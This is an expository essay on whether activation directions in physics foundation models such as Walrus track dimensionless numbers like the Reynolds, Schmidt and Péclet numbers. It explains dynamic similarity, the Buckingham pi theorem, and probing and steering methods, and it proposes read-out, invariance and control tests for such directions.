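# Should concept directions in learned models follow the dimensionless numbers of physics?

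## Background on dimensionless numbers and concept directions

A dimensionless number is a product of powers of physical quantities in which all the units cancel. The best known is the Reynolds number, which combines the speed, size, density and viscosity of a flow. Physicists use such numbers to decide when a result from one system holds in another, for instance when a measurement on a scale model applies to a full-sized aircraft. In the study of how neural networks work internally, a concept direction is a vector in the space of a network's activations that researchers take to represent a concept. They can often shift the output toward the concept by adding this vector to the activations as the network runs.

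Dimensionless numbers and concept directions can be studied together in networks that forecast physics. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for "vortex" from simulations of a sheared fluid. When they added it to the same network while it forecast a chemical reaction, the moving spots in the forecast turned into spirals. The chemical simulation contains no fluid. Its equations have two concentrations, two diffusion rates and two reaction rates, but no velocity or viscosity from which to form a Reynolds number. The network may have learned something general about how rotation arises and persists, or the transfer may be surface feature reuse, which depends on similar-looking patterns rather than shared dynamics.

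Dimensionless numbers are relevant because physicists already use them to carry results from one system to another. This method is exact for same-equation transfer, between systems that obey the same equations at different scales or parameter values. It is much less useful for cross-equation transfer, between systems that obey different equations, as in the chemical example.

### Units, similarity and a scale model

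A speed of 100 metres per second is also 360 kilometres per hour. The figure depends on the choice of units, while the behaviour of the air does not. A ratio of two speeds comes out the same in any units. The Mach number, the speed of a craft divided by the speed of sound, is such a ratio, and the Reynolds number is a slightly longer one:

Re = (density × speed × length) / viscosity

Suppose a wing that measures 4 metres from front to back moves at 100 metres per second through air at sea level. The density of the air is about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and its viscosity is about 0.000018 kilograms per metre per second. The Reynolds number is then 1.2 × 100 × 4 / 0.000018, or about 27 million. A quarter-scale model in a wind tunnel at the same speed measures 1 metre from front to back and has a Reynolds number of under 7 million, so the air may separate from the model at a different place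 than on the real wing.

Compressing the air to 4 atmospheres solves this, because its density becomes four times as high while its viscosity hardly changes, which returns the Reynolds number to 27 million. A NASA fact sheet on the wind tunnels at Langley Research Center uses the same example of a quarter-scale model at 4 atmospheres. Raising the speed fourfold would also restore the Reynolds number, but 400 metres per second is faster than sound, so shock waves would form on the model that do not form on the aircraft. The test has to match the aircraft's Mach number as well as its Reynolds number. In practice, engineers often combine pressure with cooling. The National Academies' *Appendix D* on aeronautical test parameters describes a combined factor of four for a quarter-scale model, and notes that few tunnels go beyond 3 to 5 atmospheres.

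Once the numbers match, the engineer can convert tunnel measurements to flight values. Drag scales with density, the square of speed and the square of length, so the drag on the model is 4 × 1/16, or a quarter, of the drag on the full-sized wing. A reading of 500 newtons in the tunnel means 2,000 newtons in flight. Two systems have dynamic similarity when rescaling lengths, times and other quantities gives them the same solution. The numbers that must match are called the similarity parameters of the problem. The two systems must also have the same shape and the same rescaled initial and boundary conditions.

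By the Buckingham pi theorem, which Edgar Buckingham set out in 1914, a physical law that relates n quantities involving k independent dimensions (such as mass, length and time) can be written as a relation among n − k dimensionless numbers. For a wing at low speed, the five quantities are drag, density, speed, length and viscosity. They involve three dimensions, so the law relates two dimensionless numbers. These are the Reynolds number and a drag coefficient, which is drag divided by density, speed squared and length squared. The drag coefficient must therefore be a function of the Reynolds number alone. An engineer can test ten values of the Reynolds number in ten runs, instead of using 10,000 runs to test every combination of ten values for each of the four inputs.

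The theorem does not give the function, which has to come from experiment or from solving the equations. Nor does it pick out one set of numbers, since products and powers of dimensionless numbers are dimensionless too. It also depends on a correct list of quantities. Near the speed of sound, the list for the wing needs a sixth quantity, the speed of sound, which adds a third dimensionless number, the Mach number. Taking logarithms turns products into sums, which makes it possible to compare dimensionless numbers with directions in a network.

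### Five named numbers

Five dimensionless numbers, each comparing two effects, recur in the experiments on physics networks. In the table, U is a typical speed and L is a typical length. The kinematic viscosity ν, which is viscosity divided by density, measures how fast momentum spreads through the fluid. D measures how fast a dissolved substance spreads, and κ measures how fast heat spreads.

| Number | Formula | Effect on top | Effect below |
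|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds (Re) | UL/ν | inertia of the moving fluid | viscous friction |
| Schmidt (Sc) | ν/D | spreading of momentum | spreading of a dissolved substance |
| Péclet (Pe) | UL/D | transport by the flow | transport by diffusion |
| Prandtl (Pr) | ν/κ | spreading of momentum | spreading of heat |
| Rayleigh (Ra) | gβΔT L³/(νκ) | buoyancy from heating | damping by viscosity and heat conduction |

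In the last row, g is gravity, β is the rate at which the fluid expands with temperature, and ΔT is the temperature difference across the layer. The fluid stays still and conducts heat until the Rayleigh number reaches a critical value, roughly 1,700 for a layer between two rigid plates, and then begins to turn over.

The Schmidt and Prandtl numbers are properties of the fluid. The other three depend on the size of the system, and the Reynolds and Péclet numbers also depend on the flow speed. The five are not independent. The Péclet number equals Re × Sc (or Re × Pr for heat instead of a dissolved substance), so raising the Schmidt number at a fixed Reynolds number raises the Péclet number by the same factor. If something in a network responds to this change, that alone does not show whether it responds to the Schmidt number or the Péclet number.

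### Directions inside a network

A neural network processes an input in layers, and the numbers that each layer passes to the next are called its activations. In a network that works on images or simulated fields, each small patch of the grid has its own list of activations at every layer. A list of 2,816 activations is a point in a space of 2,816 dimensions, and some directions in that space may have a meaning.

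Researchers usually find a concept direction by running the network on examples that have a property and examples that lack it, averaging the activations in each group, and subtracting the second average from the first. The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". A weakness of this method, which *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes for text, is that the direction also includes other factors that occur together with the concept in the examples. For example, if the flows with vortices in a sample are also better mixed, the direction will partly represent mixing.

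Subtraction makes sense only if concepts correspond to directions. The linear representation hypothesis, in its popular form, holds that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that a large share assume the hypothesis to justify their methods. The strong version, that all features are directions, is false. For example, language models place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, has many supporting cases, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is hard to refute and that finding a direction for one feature in one model does not show that one exists for another feature or in another model. They conclude that a claim of linearity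 is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

The word "linear" is also ambiguous. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three meanings: a linear classifier can read the concept off the activations, moving the activations along a direction changes the output, and the activations are a sum of such directions. Researchers often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Similarly, physicists count two descriptions as the same if a change of units turns one into the other.

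A probe tests the first of these meanings. It is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to predict a known quantity from the activations. Its accuracy can depend heavily on how that quantity is defined. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when trained to tell black pieces from white ones, but 99% when trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The activations encoded the board relative to the current player, whereas the researchers had first looked for piece color. The same could happen in physics, where a network may encode the logarithm of the Reynolds number, or the Péclet number in its place, and a linear probe for the Reynolds number itself would do poorly. Even an untrained network's activations carry a good deal of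 information about its input, so a probe's high accuracy is weak evidence of learning until it is compared with the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network.

Steering tests whether a direction has an effect. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps: choose a concept, compute a vector for it, and add that vector to the activations at certain layers while the network runs. The activations a become a + αv, where v is the concept direction and α sets the strength. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. Steering has altered language models' tone, factuality and tendency to refuse requests. A probe shows only that information is present, whereas successful steering shows that later layers respond to the direction. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) reports experiments on two-dimensional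 fluid flow in which probes could read information from a network but steering failed.

Both methods need someone to name the concept beforehand, whereas a sparse autoencoder, a second network, learns features without being given concepts. It expresses the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The method is motivated by superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more features in a layer than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, trained a sparse autoencoder that expands 2,816 activations of a physics network into 22,528 features, with 32 active at a time. The features come without labels, so a researcher has to work out what each one responds to, usually by comparing it with quantities physicists already measure.

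### The Well, and the difference between a parameter and a state

Most of the training data for the network in the vortex experiment come from *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of 15 terabytes of simulations in 16 datasets. The datasets range from sound waves in a maze to exploding stars. Specialists in each field ran the simulations with their own solvers, and each run is a series of snapshots on a regular grid.

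The shear-flow dataset, which matters most here, shows layers of fluid sliding past each other in opposite directions. The boundary between them can roll up into vortices, and a passive tracer, like a dye, makes the motion visible. The dataset has 1,120 runs of 200 snapshots each, with 40 starting arrangements for every pairing of four Reynolds numbers from 10,000 to 500,000 and seven Schmidt numbers from 0.1 to 10. Another dataset covers a layer of fluid heated from below, at Rayleigh numbers from a million to ten billion and Prandtl numbers from 0.1 to 10. The chemical dataset contains solutions of the Gray–Scott equations, in which one substance turns into another while both diffuse. Its diffusion rates are constant, and which of six patterns forms depends on the rates at which one substance is fed in and the other removed. These rates are similar for gliders (0.014 and 0.054) and spirals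 (0.018 and 0.051).

The shear-flow equations are dimensionless. Ohana and colleagues set the viscosity to 1/Re and the tracer's diffusivity to 1/(Re × Sc), the inverse of the Péclet number. A run at a Reynolds number of 10,000 can therefore represent a large, slow flow or a small, fast one. For their simulations of magnetised gas, they state that a user may assign any physical size and density to the box, as long as the Mach numbers for sound and for magnetic waves stay constant. Both are textbook examples of dynamic similarity. Training on such dimensionless data does not by itself show a network the same flow in two sets of units, so testing whether the network treats rescaled copies alike requires making those copies.

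For each dataset, Ohana and colleagues list separately the physical parameters they varied and the fields in the files. A control parameter is a number set before the simulation runs, such as the Reynolds or Schmidt number. A state quantity is measured in the evolving field. Examples are vorticity (the local rate of spin), enstrophy (the square of the vorticity added up over the whole domain) and the drag on a wing. A regime is a qualitative kind of behaviour, such as laminar flow (smooth parallel layers) or flow with vortices.

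State quantities can change during a run while control parameters stay fixed. A shear flow may begin as smooth layers, roll up into vortices and later decay, which changes its vorticity but not its Reynolds number. Two runs at the same Reynolds number can also look quite different at the same moment because they started differently. A direction that separates snapshots with vortices from snapshots without them is therefore primarily a direction for a state. It might also follow the Reynolds number, because the two are related, but that needs separate evidence. Most of the experiments on physics networks use state quantities or regimes to find their directions, while the rule for carrying results between systems is about control parameters.

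A dimensionless number is not necessarily a control parameter, either. In the magnetised-gas simulations, the Mach number for magnetic waves is the speed of the gas divided by the speed of those waves. In the runs with a weak field, it starts at 7 and settles near 2 as the turbulence strengthens the field. The list of varied parameters gives it as 2.0, even though that value is an outcome of the flow.

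### Walrus

Walrus is a physics foundation model, a single network pretrained to forecast many physical systems. Michael McCabe and colleagues at Polymathic AI introduced it in November 2025. According to Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, it has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 19 physical scenarios, with most of the data coming from The Well, Polymathic AI's dataset. An encoder compresses each snapshot into a coarse grid of patches, with 32 patches per side for two-dimensional systems, regardless of the original resolution. The patches then pass through 40 transformer blocks, each of which relates a patch to its own past and to other places in the same snapshot. A decoder turns the result back into fields.

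The training task is to predict the next state from a short history. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald gave the network six snapshots at a time. Fear and colleagues add that Walrus outputs the change from one step to the next rather than the whole new state, and that its predictions can be used as inputs to produce a longer forecast. The task does not require a Reynolds number, so if the network represents one, it does so because that helps with the forecast.

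Whether a network needs to represent a dimensionless number depends on its inputs. Fear and colleagues describe the input as a sequence of previous states, which may or may not include the control parameters. The Well records these parameters, so a designer could supply them. A network that gets the Reynolds number as an input could copy it into its activations, so finding it there with a probe would show very little. If the network gets only the fields, it has to infer the number from how they change over time. In the units of the shear-flow dataset, viscosity alone shrinks a ripple with a wavelength of 0.1 by about a third in one unit of time at a Reynolds number of 10,000, but by less than 1% at 500,000. Several successive snapshots show this difference, although stretching and folding blur it in a real flow. A single snapshot may not show it at all.

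Normalisation, the rescaling of inputs before they enter a network, raises a similar difficulty, and neither Fear and colleagues nor Rosenfeld and Sonnewald describe this step in their summaries of Walrus. If a designer divides every velocity field by its own typical size, two flows of the same shape, one twice as fast as the other, look identical in any single snapshot. Only the distance that structures travel between snapshots distinguishes them. Some of the equivalence between rescaled flows would then come from the preprocessing rather than from learning. If the designer instead used one fixed scale for all flows, the inputs would keep the difference in speed, and the network would have to learn to treat the two flows alike.

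## What it would mean for a direction to track a dimensionless number

Logarithms turn a dimensionless number into a weighted sum, which is also the form in which a linear probe reads activations. For the Reynolds number, with speed U, length L and kinematic viscosity ν,

log Re = log U + log L − log ν

The weights 1, 1 and −1 are the exponents in the original formula. Suppose the flow also carries a dissolved substance with diffusivity D. The logarithms of U, L, ν and D, in that order, are then the flow's coordinates in a four-dimensional space, and each dimensionless number is described by a list of four weights, its exponent vector.

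| Number | Formula | Exponent vector (U, L, ν, D) |
|---|---|---|
| Reynolds | UL/ν | (1, 1, −1, 0) |
| Schmidt | ν/D | (0, 0, 1, −1) |
| Péclet | UL/D | (1, 1, 0, −1) |

The relation Pe = Re × Sc becomes a sum: adding the first two vectors gives the third.

In the simplest sense, a direction in activation space tracks the Reynolds number if a weighted sum of the activations rises and falls with log Re. The choice of the logarithm affects the result. Going from a Reynolds number of 10,000 to 50,000 is the same step in log Re as going from 100,000 to 500,000. If the network instead represents the viscosity (1/Re in The Well's shear flow), the first step is ten times as large as the second, and a linear probe for log Re fits poorly.

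### Physical directions and unit-scaling directions

Most lists of four weights do not give a dimensionless number. *The Algebra of Units* (Valorani, 2026) finds the ones that do by the standard method of writing the units of the quantities as a matrix. The base units for the four quantities here are length and time.

| Quantity | Power of length | Power of time |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | −1 |
| L | 1 | 0 |
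| ν | 2 | −1 |
| D | 2 | −1 |

Weights (a, b, c, d) give a dimensionless number if the powers of length and the powers of time both add up to zero:

a + b + 2c + 2d = 0

−a − c − d = 0

The solutions form the null space of the transposed matrix. Two equations in four unknowns leave a plane of solutions, so there are two independent dimensionless numbers, as the Buckingham pi theorem requires (4 − 2 = 2). The Reynolds, Schmidt and Péclet vectors all lie in this plane, and any two of them span it.

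The columns of the matrix are the unit-scaling directions. If every length doubles while times stay the same, the speed and the length double and the two diffusivities quadruple. In logarithms, the point moves by log 2 times (1, 1, 2, 2), which is the length column. If every process takes twice as long, the point moves by log 2 times (−1, 0, −1, −1), which is the time column. The exponent vector of a dimensionless number has a dot product of zero with each column, by the two equations above, so the unit-scaling directions are perpendicular to the Reynolds, Schmidt and Péclet vectors. Valorani calls them gauge directions and splits the space of k measured quantities into k − n physical directions, which change some dimensionless number, and n unit-scaling directions, which change none.

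A move along a unit-scaling direction can represent either the same flow in other units or a second flow of a different size. *Similarity Learning with neural networks* (Sanfins, Ramos and Naiff, 2024) gives the example of doubling the speed and halving the diameter in a smooth pipe, which leaves the Reynolds number and the friction factor the same. With the fluid unchanged, the move is (1, −1, 0, 0) times log 2, which combines the two columns, scaling lengths by a half and times by a quarter.

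### Why the angles mean little

The vectors of named dimensionless numbers are seldom perpendicular. The Reynolds and Péclet vectors have a dot product of 2 and a length of √3 each, so the angle between them is about 48 degrees. The Reynolds and Schmidt vectors are about 114 degrees apart. Valorani's main example is a compressor with five measured quantities: flow rate, head (the pressure rise divided by density), rotation speed, diameter and the speed of sound. Engineers describe it with a flow coefficient, a head coefficient and a Mach number, whose exponent vectors have dot products of 8, −4 and −4. A method that returns perpendicular axes, such as principal component analysis, therefore cannot return all three numbers directly.

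The 48-degree angle between the Reynolds and Péclet directions depends partly on which quantities people measure, so looking for the same angle inside a network may be a poor test. An engineer who recorded the area A = L² instead of the length would write the Reynolds number as UA^½/ν, and its angle to the Péclet number would be 56 degrees. The dot products with the unit-scaling directions would still be zero, because A has half the exponent of L but twice the power of length.

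Activations have the same ambiguity. Say two directions in a layer are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. If we multiply the first activation by 3 and divide the weights applied to it in the next linear step by 3, the network's forecasts stay the same, but the directions become (3, 1) and (3, −1), about 37 degrees apart. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes this point about cosine similarity, the usual measure of the angle between directions, and *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) makes it about the ordinary dot product. Any invertible linear map of the activations keeps straight lines straight, so a claim about lines alone gives no reason to prefer one set of angles.

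Training a network to forecast only weakly constrains the geometry of its internal representations, as Rosenfeld and Sonnewald note. Even a matching angle could be a coincidence. Suppose a network stored log Re and log Sc along two perpendicular directions at equal strength. Its reading direction for log Pe, their sum, would be at 45 degrees to the one for log Re. That is close to 48 degrees, but its Reynolds and Schmidt directions would be 90 degrees apart instead of 114. Perpendicular directions are even weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues recount that researchers weakened a claim that separable concepts in language models are perpendicular, after others pointed out that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular too. In a layer with 2,816 activations, two random directions typically lie within a degree or two of a right angle.

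The four-quantity example also shows that reading a number and changing it require different vectors. The vector (1, 1, −1, 0) gives the correct weights for reading log Re. Moving the flow along this vector raises the speed and the length and lowers the viscosity, all by equal factors. This raises the Reynolds number, but it also lowers the Schmidt number, because the viscosity falls while the diffusivity stays the same. Moving along (2, 2, −1, −1), or raising only the speed, raises the Reynolds number and keeps the Schmidt number constant. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* describes the same difference in networks. A probe's weights and a steering vector both have one entry per activation, but they change in different ways when the coordinates of the activations change, so equating them needs an extra assumption. A probe that reads the Reynolds number well therefore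 does not by itself give the direction for changing it.

### Matching a subspace instead of a named number

The set of dimensionless numbers is not unique. Re and Sc describe a flow as completely as Re and Pe do, or as Re² and Re × Sc³. History and convenience determine which of these have names. In the compressor example, Valorani searched the null space for vectors of whole numbers no larger than 4 and found 69, only three of which are the textbook numbers. To pick those out, the user has to specify that rotation speed and diameter are the machine's characteristic scales.

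In *A Tutorial on Dimensionless Learning*, Gan and Xie (2025) generated 100 data points in which seven inputs affect the output only through two dimensionless numbers, then trained a small network many times to recover the exponents. The learned exponent vectors spread over the plane spanned by the two original vectors instead of clustering around them. A function of log Re and log Sc, for example, can also be written as a function of any two independent combinations of them, so prediction error alone does not favor the named pair.

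A researcher can therefore ask whether the directions in a network match the subspace of dimensionless numbers, but not whether the network represents the Reynolds number rather than the Péclet number. Finding a direction that follows log Re + 0.4 log Sc should count as a success, while finding one that follows a combination outside the subspace, such as U/L, which has units of one over time, should count as a failure.

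The subspace narrows when the output depends on only some of the dimensionless numbers. In The Well's shear flow, for example, the tracer is passive, so the Schmidt number affects the tracer but not the velocity. The flow regime can narrow the subspace further. In *AI Buckingham*, Cheng, Zhang and He (2026) analysed 1,200 values of pipe friction computed from standard formulas, in which friction can depend on the Reynolds number and on the roughness of the wall relative to the pipe's diameter. Their method split the data at a Reynolds number of about 3,000. Friction depended on the Reynolds number alone below that value and mainly on the relative roughness above it. A network trained only on fast flow in rough pipes would therefore have little need for a Reynolds direction, and the lack of one would not be evidence that it had failed to learn the physics.

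Some useful combinations have exponents that dimensional analysis alone cannot supply, as Sanfins and colleagues stress. For turbulent flow through rough pipes, the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2006 that friction measurements at many speeds and roughnesses fall onto one curve if one multiplies the friction factor by Re^¼ and plots it against Re^¾ × r/D, where r is the size of the sand grains on the wall and D here is the pipe's diameter. This combination is still dimensionless and lies in the subspace, so a network that represented it would pass a subspace test but fail a test for the Reynolds number.

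### When viscosity and the Reynolds number are the same label

The shear-flow runs in The Well create a more serious difficulty. Because their equations are dimensionless, the reference speed and length equal 1 in every run, and only the viscosity and the diffusivity vary. In the four-dimensional space of logarithms, each run therefore sits at

(0, 0, −log Re, −log Re − log Sc)

The first two entries never change, so the data cannot determine their weights. The Reynolds vector (1, 1, −1, 0) gives the same reading on every run as (0, 0, −1, 0), which is the viscosity with its sign reversed, and as (5, −3, −1, 0), which corresponds to no quantity anyone uses. Of these three, only the Reynolds vector is perpendicular to the unit-scaling directions. A probe could predict the Reynolds number perfectly on every run and still be reading viscosity. The Péclet number and the diffusivity are confounded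 in the same way. Separating the Reynolds number from the viscosity requires runs in which the speed or the length changes while the viscosity does not.

Whether a direction tracks viscosity or the Reynolds number would matter as soon as someone used it elsewhere. If the flow moves twice as fast in the same fluid, the Reynolds number doubles but the viscosity stays the same. A direction that tracks viscosity would work on other simulations written in the same dimensionless form, but fail on the same flows expressed in metres and seconds.

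The starting states weaken the confound slightly. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald describe each run as starting with a certain number of shear layers, at certain positions and with a certain width. Because the width is a length, it can also define a Reynolds number, which can differ between two runs both labeled 10,000. This could help an analysis that accounts for the width, but it could otherwise mislead, because a network that represented the width-based number would look inaccurate when judged against the dataset's label.

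The nominal Reynolds number may also be an inaccurate label. Ohana and colleagues advise against using The Well to test methods that infer viscosity from a series of snapshots, because many of the simulations are not fully resolved. When a grid is too coarse for the smallest eddies, how fast they fade depends on the numerical method as well as the stated viscosity. If a probe fails to recover the nominal Reynolds number, the network may still be tracking the dissipation that actually occurs in the simulated flow.

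Older work on finding dimensionless numbers had a similar gap in the data, which knowledge of the units filled. *Dimensionally Consistent Learning with Buckingham Pi* (Bakarji, Callaham and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which an algorithm had to find the combination that governs the speed of a smooth flow near a flat plate. The textbook answer is y√(U/νx), where x is the distance along the plate, y the distance from it, U the speed of the incoming flow and ν its viscosity. The algorithm came very close, with exponents of 1 for y, −0.49 for x, 0.51 for U and −0.51 for ν. However, all 100 training points came from one flow with a speed of 0.01 metres per second and a single viscosity, so the data could determine only the exponents of y and x. The other two followed from a constraint that Bakarji and colleagues had imposed, which required the metres and seconds to cancel. Given the exponents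 of y and x, only 0.51 for U and −0.51 for ν satisfy it. A network that receives arrays of numbers without units has no such constraint, so it would need data in which U and ν vary to determine their exponents.

### How algorithms find dimensionless numbers

Algorithms that search for dimensionless numbers show roughly how much help the task requires. BuckiNet, one of three methods that Bakarji and colleagues introduced, is a neural network whose first layer takes the logarithms of the inputs, forms weighted sums and exponentiates the results, so that layer's weights are exponents. A penalty during training pushes them toward the null space. In one test, on 3,000 simulations of a bead sliding on a rotating hoop, BuckiNet recovered the exponents of two known dimensionless numbers to within about 0.01. With other settings, it returned one of those numbers multiplied by another dimensionless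 group, an example of the non-uniqueness described above.

BuckiNet has also succeeded without the penalty. Bakarji and colleagues gave it the length, mass, gravity and time for a simulated swinging pendulum and trained it to predict the angle. Without information about units, it found gt²/L, which is dimensionless and appears in the textbook solution for small swings. The length, mass and gravity varied across 100 combinations, each sampled at 100 times, so the data alone ruled out other exponents. This is the most encouraging precedent for forecasting networks, since it shows that learning to predict can lead to a dimensionless number when the inputs vary freely. Bakarji and colleagues caution that this does not happen in general, especially in problems with more dimensions. The pendulum network also had a single unit in its first layer, which forced it to combine four inputs into one product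 of powers. A forecasting network has thousands of activations per patch, so it does not have to compress its inputs this way.

Later methods rely less on a particular model. *Dimensionless learning based on information* (Yuan and Lozano-Durán, 2025) scores each candidate by its mutual information with the output, which measures how much knowing the candidate reduces uncertainty about the output. It then uses the score to derive a lower limit on the error of any model that uses only that candidate. Re and Re^⅓ get the same score because each determines the other, so the score avoids the dependence on coordinates that makes angles unreliable.

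Cheng and colleagues now automate most of the procedure. A language model reads a description of the problem, assigns units to each quantity and checks them against a reference collection of 247 entries. Software then computes the null space and searches it for the combination with the highest mutual information, and a clustering step looks for separate regimes. The system recovered established results in most of ten physical problems, using datasets of 90 to about 1,200 samples. Given seven quantities and 182 measurements for heat transfer in a fluid heated from below, it returned the cube root of the Rayleigh number. For a flow through a magnetic field, the exponents for the field and for electrical resistivity were −0.005 and 0.003, and the system dropped both quantities.

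These methods work with far less data than a physics foundation model gets, but a person first has to choose the output and a short table of named input quantities. According to Gan and Xie, no existing method chooses the inputs itself, and existing methods rarely recover more than two dimensionless numbers. They also found that results worsen when each input takes only a few values. In their test with three values per input, the exponents scattered unless an added penalty favoured simple fractions. The shear-flow dataset has only four Reynolds numbers, so a probe's exact relation to log Re would be hard to establish there even without the viscosity confound.

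Valorani's method needs neither units nor a chosen output, but it requires a demanding experiment. For each of 400 operating conditions of the simulated compressor, Valorani generated 40 versions with different diameters and rotation speeds but the same dimensionless numbers, giving 16,000 measurements in total. Within each condition, the logarithms of the measurements can vary only along the unit-scaling directions. A singular value decomposition, which sorts directions by how much the data vary along them, gave values of 794 and 277 for the first two directions and zero, to machine precision, for the other three. Those three directions span the space of dimensionless numbers. Valorani proves that this recovery is exact if the scales vary in every independent way.

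The same paper's broader theorem, that the logarithms of all physically consistent data lie within the space of physical directions, is too strong. Measurements on machines of different sizes also spread along the unit-scaling directions, and the 40 versions rely on this. The procedure also requires someone to know which measurements belong to the same condition, although Valorani describes it as needing no prior physics. The programmer of a simulation knows this because the program sets the dimensionless numbers, but in a laboratory one would often need those numbers to sort the measurements. This is no obstacle to testing a network, since the experimenter can make rescaled copies of a simulation and knows which ones match.

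### Three grades of alignment

The phrase "the network represents the Reynolds number" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence. Below, a(x) is the network's activations on run x, w is a probe's weights, and v is a steering direction.

**Read-out** means that the number can be read from the activations, so that w·a(x) plus a constant is close to log Re on runs the probe has not seen. Because the choice of dimensionless numbers is not unique, the target can be any independent combinations that span the relevant subspace. Searching for the Reynolds number in the short code of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a field and reconstructs it, tests read-out. In The Well's shear flow, a pure viscosity direction would pass this test.

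**Invariance** means that the reading stays the same when the experimenter rescales the run. If x′ is a copy of x moved along a unit-scaling direction, w·a(x′) should equal w·a(x). A viscosity direction fails this test because doubling all lengths while keeping times the same quadruples the viscosity, which shifts the reading for log ν by about 1.4 (the natural logarithm of 4) but leaves log Re unchanged. The test has to cover both length and time scaling, because a direction for the rate U/L would pass if only lengths were rescaled. Invariance counts only together with read-out, because a reading that never changes is also invariant. Some of the invariance may also come from normalisation rather than training. Unlike an angle, the test result is the same in any coordinates for the activations, as long as the probe's weights change with them.

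**Control.** Pushing the activations along v changes the forecast as changing the number would. When the network forecasts a flow at a Reynolds number of 10,000 and a researcher adds αv to its activations, the forecast should match a simulation that starts from the same state at a higher Reynolds number. If the activations follow log Re, doubling α should square the factor by which the Reynolds number rises. The same v should also work on rescaled copies of the flow. Producing more vortices is not enough, because vortices are part of the flow's state and v could add them without changing the Reynolds number.

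The control test can be made precise for shear flow. Suppose the push is meant to raise the Reynolds number from 10,000 to 500,000 at a constant Schmidt number. A velocity ripple with a wavelength of 0.1 should then lose less than 1% of its height in one unit of time, instead of a third. The tracer's diffusivity should also fall by a factor of 50, so fine streaks of dye should stay sharp for longer. If v changes only the viscosity, the velocity ripples will last as long as they should, but the dye will diffuse as fast as before.

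## What physical similarity does and does not carry between systems

The invariance and control tests rest on the assumption that a network should treat two flows with equal dimensionless numbers alike. The argument for this begins with the fact that a law of physics has to hold in any units. Dimensionless numbers do not depend on the choice of units, so they are the natural candidates for what carries over from one system to another.

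This argument has a gap, because a change of units redescribes one system, while similarity relates two systems of different sizes. *Why dimensional analysis works* (Maruoka, 2026) closes the gap by treating every physical quantity as a numerical value times a unit. The numerical value of a 2-metre pipe's length becomes 200 if we switch to centimetres, or if we keep the metre and build a pipe a hundred times as long. A relation that holds under every change of units therefore also holds between systems of different sizes, provided that all the relevant quantities change in the corresponding proportions.

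Experiments support this over a wide range. *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science* (Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly, 2011) compares two devices for measuring friction in pipes. One is a 34-metre "superpipe" at Princeton that weighs about 25 tons and contains compressed air. The other is a 28-centimetre tube at the University of Oregon that weighs about an ounce and contains liquid helium or one of several gases. At equal Reynolds numbers, their friction factors agree to within about 2%.

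### Rescaling an equation until one number remains

The advection–diffusion equation describes a dye that a flow carries along while it spreads by diffusion. In one dimension, with concentration s, flow speed u and diffusivity D, it reads

∂s/∂t + u ∂s/∂x = D ∂²s/∂x²

The tracer in The Well's shear flow obeys the two-dimensional version. Now choose a typical length L, speed U and concentration S, and measure everything relative to them: x = Lx′, u = Uu′, t = (L/U)t′ and s = Ss′. Each derivative in x contributes a factor of 1/L, and the derivative in t contributes U/L:

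(SU/L) ∂s′/∂t′ + (SU/L) u′ ∂s′/∂x′ = (SD/L²) ∂²s′/∂x′²

Dividing by SU/L gives

∂s′/∂t′ + u′ ∂s′/∂x′ = (1/Pe) ∂²s′/∂x′², where Pe = UL/D

Only the Péclet number remains. The concentration S drops out because every term contains s exactly once, so doubling the dye doubles the concentration everywhere and changes nothing else.

Suppose water flows at 1 millimetre per second through a channel 1 centimetre wide, carrying a dye whose diffusivity is a billionth of a square metre per second. The Péclet number is 0.001 × 0.01 / 0.000000001, or 10,000. A channel 10 centimetres wide with a flow of 0.1 millimetres per second has the same Péclet number. The time unit L/U, the width divided by the flow speed, is 10 seconds in the small channel and 1,000 seconds in the large one. The pattern of dye in the small channel after 20 seconds therefore appears in the large channel after 2,000 seconds, ten times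 as big.

This works only if the two rescaled problems are identical. The channels need the same shape, and the dye must start in the same pattern relative to the width and behave the same way at the walls and ends. The rescaled velocity u′ must also match everywhere. Both channels contain water, so their Reynolds numbers are also equal (10 in each). If one contained syrup, the rescaled velocities could differ even at equal Péclet numbers.

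Physically similar systems must obey the same equations, but they can be made of different substances. According to Bolster and colleagues, a 110-metre submarine moving at 10 metres per second has a Reynolds number of 1.13 billion, and a cold, pressurised wind tunnel at Langley has reached about 1 billion. Air can therefore replace water in such tests as long as the flow stays well below the speed of sound.

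Two flows can look alike without being dynamically similar. Bolster and colleagues distinguish geometric similarity (all lengths in proportion, including surface roughness), kinematic similarity (velocities in proportion at all corresponding points) and dynamic similarity (forces in proportion as well). Sterrett (2009), in *Similarity and Dimensional Analysis*, describes physical similarity as extending the geometrical idea from ratios of lengths to ratios of other quantities. Two snapshots with the same swirls in the same places may therefore show flows that are only geometrically similar.

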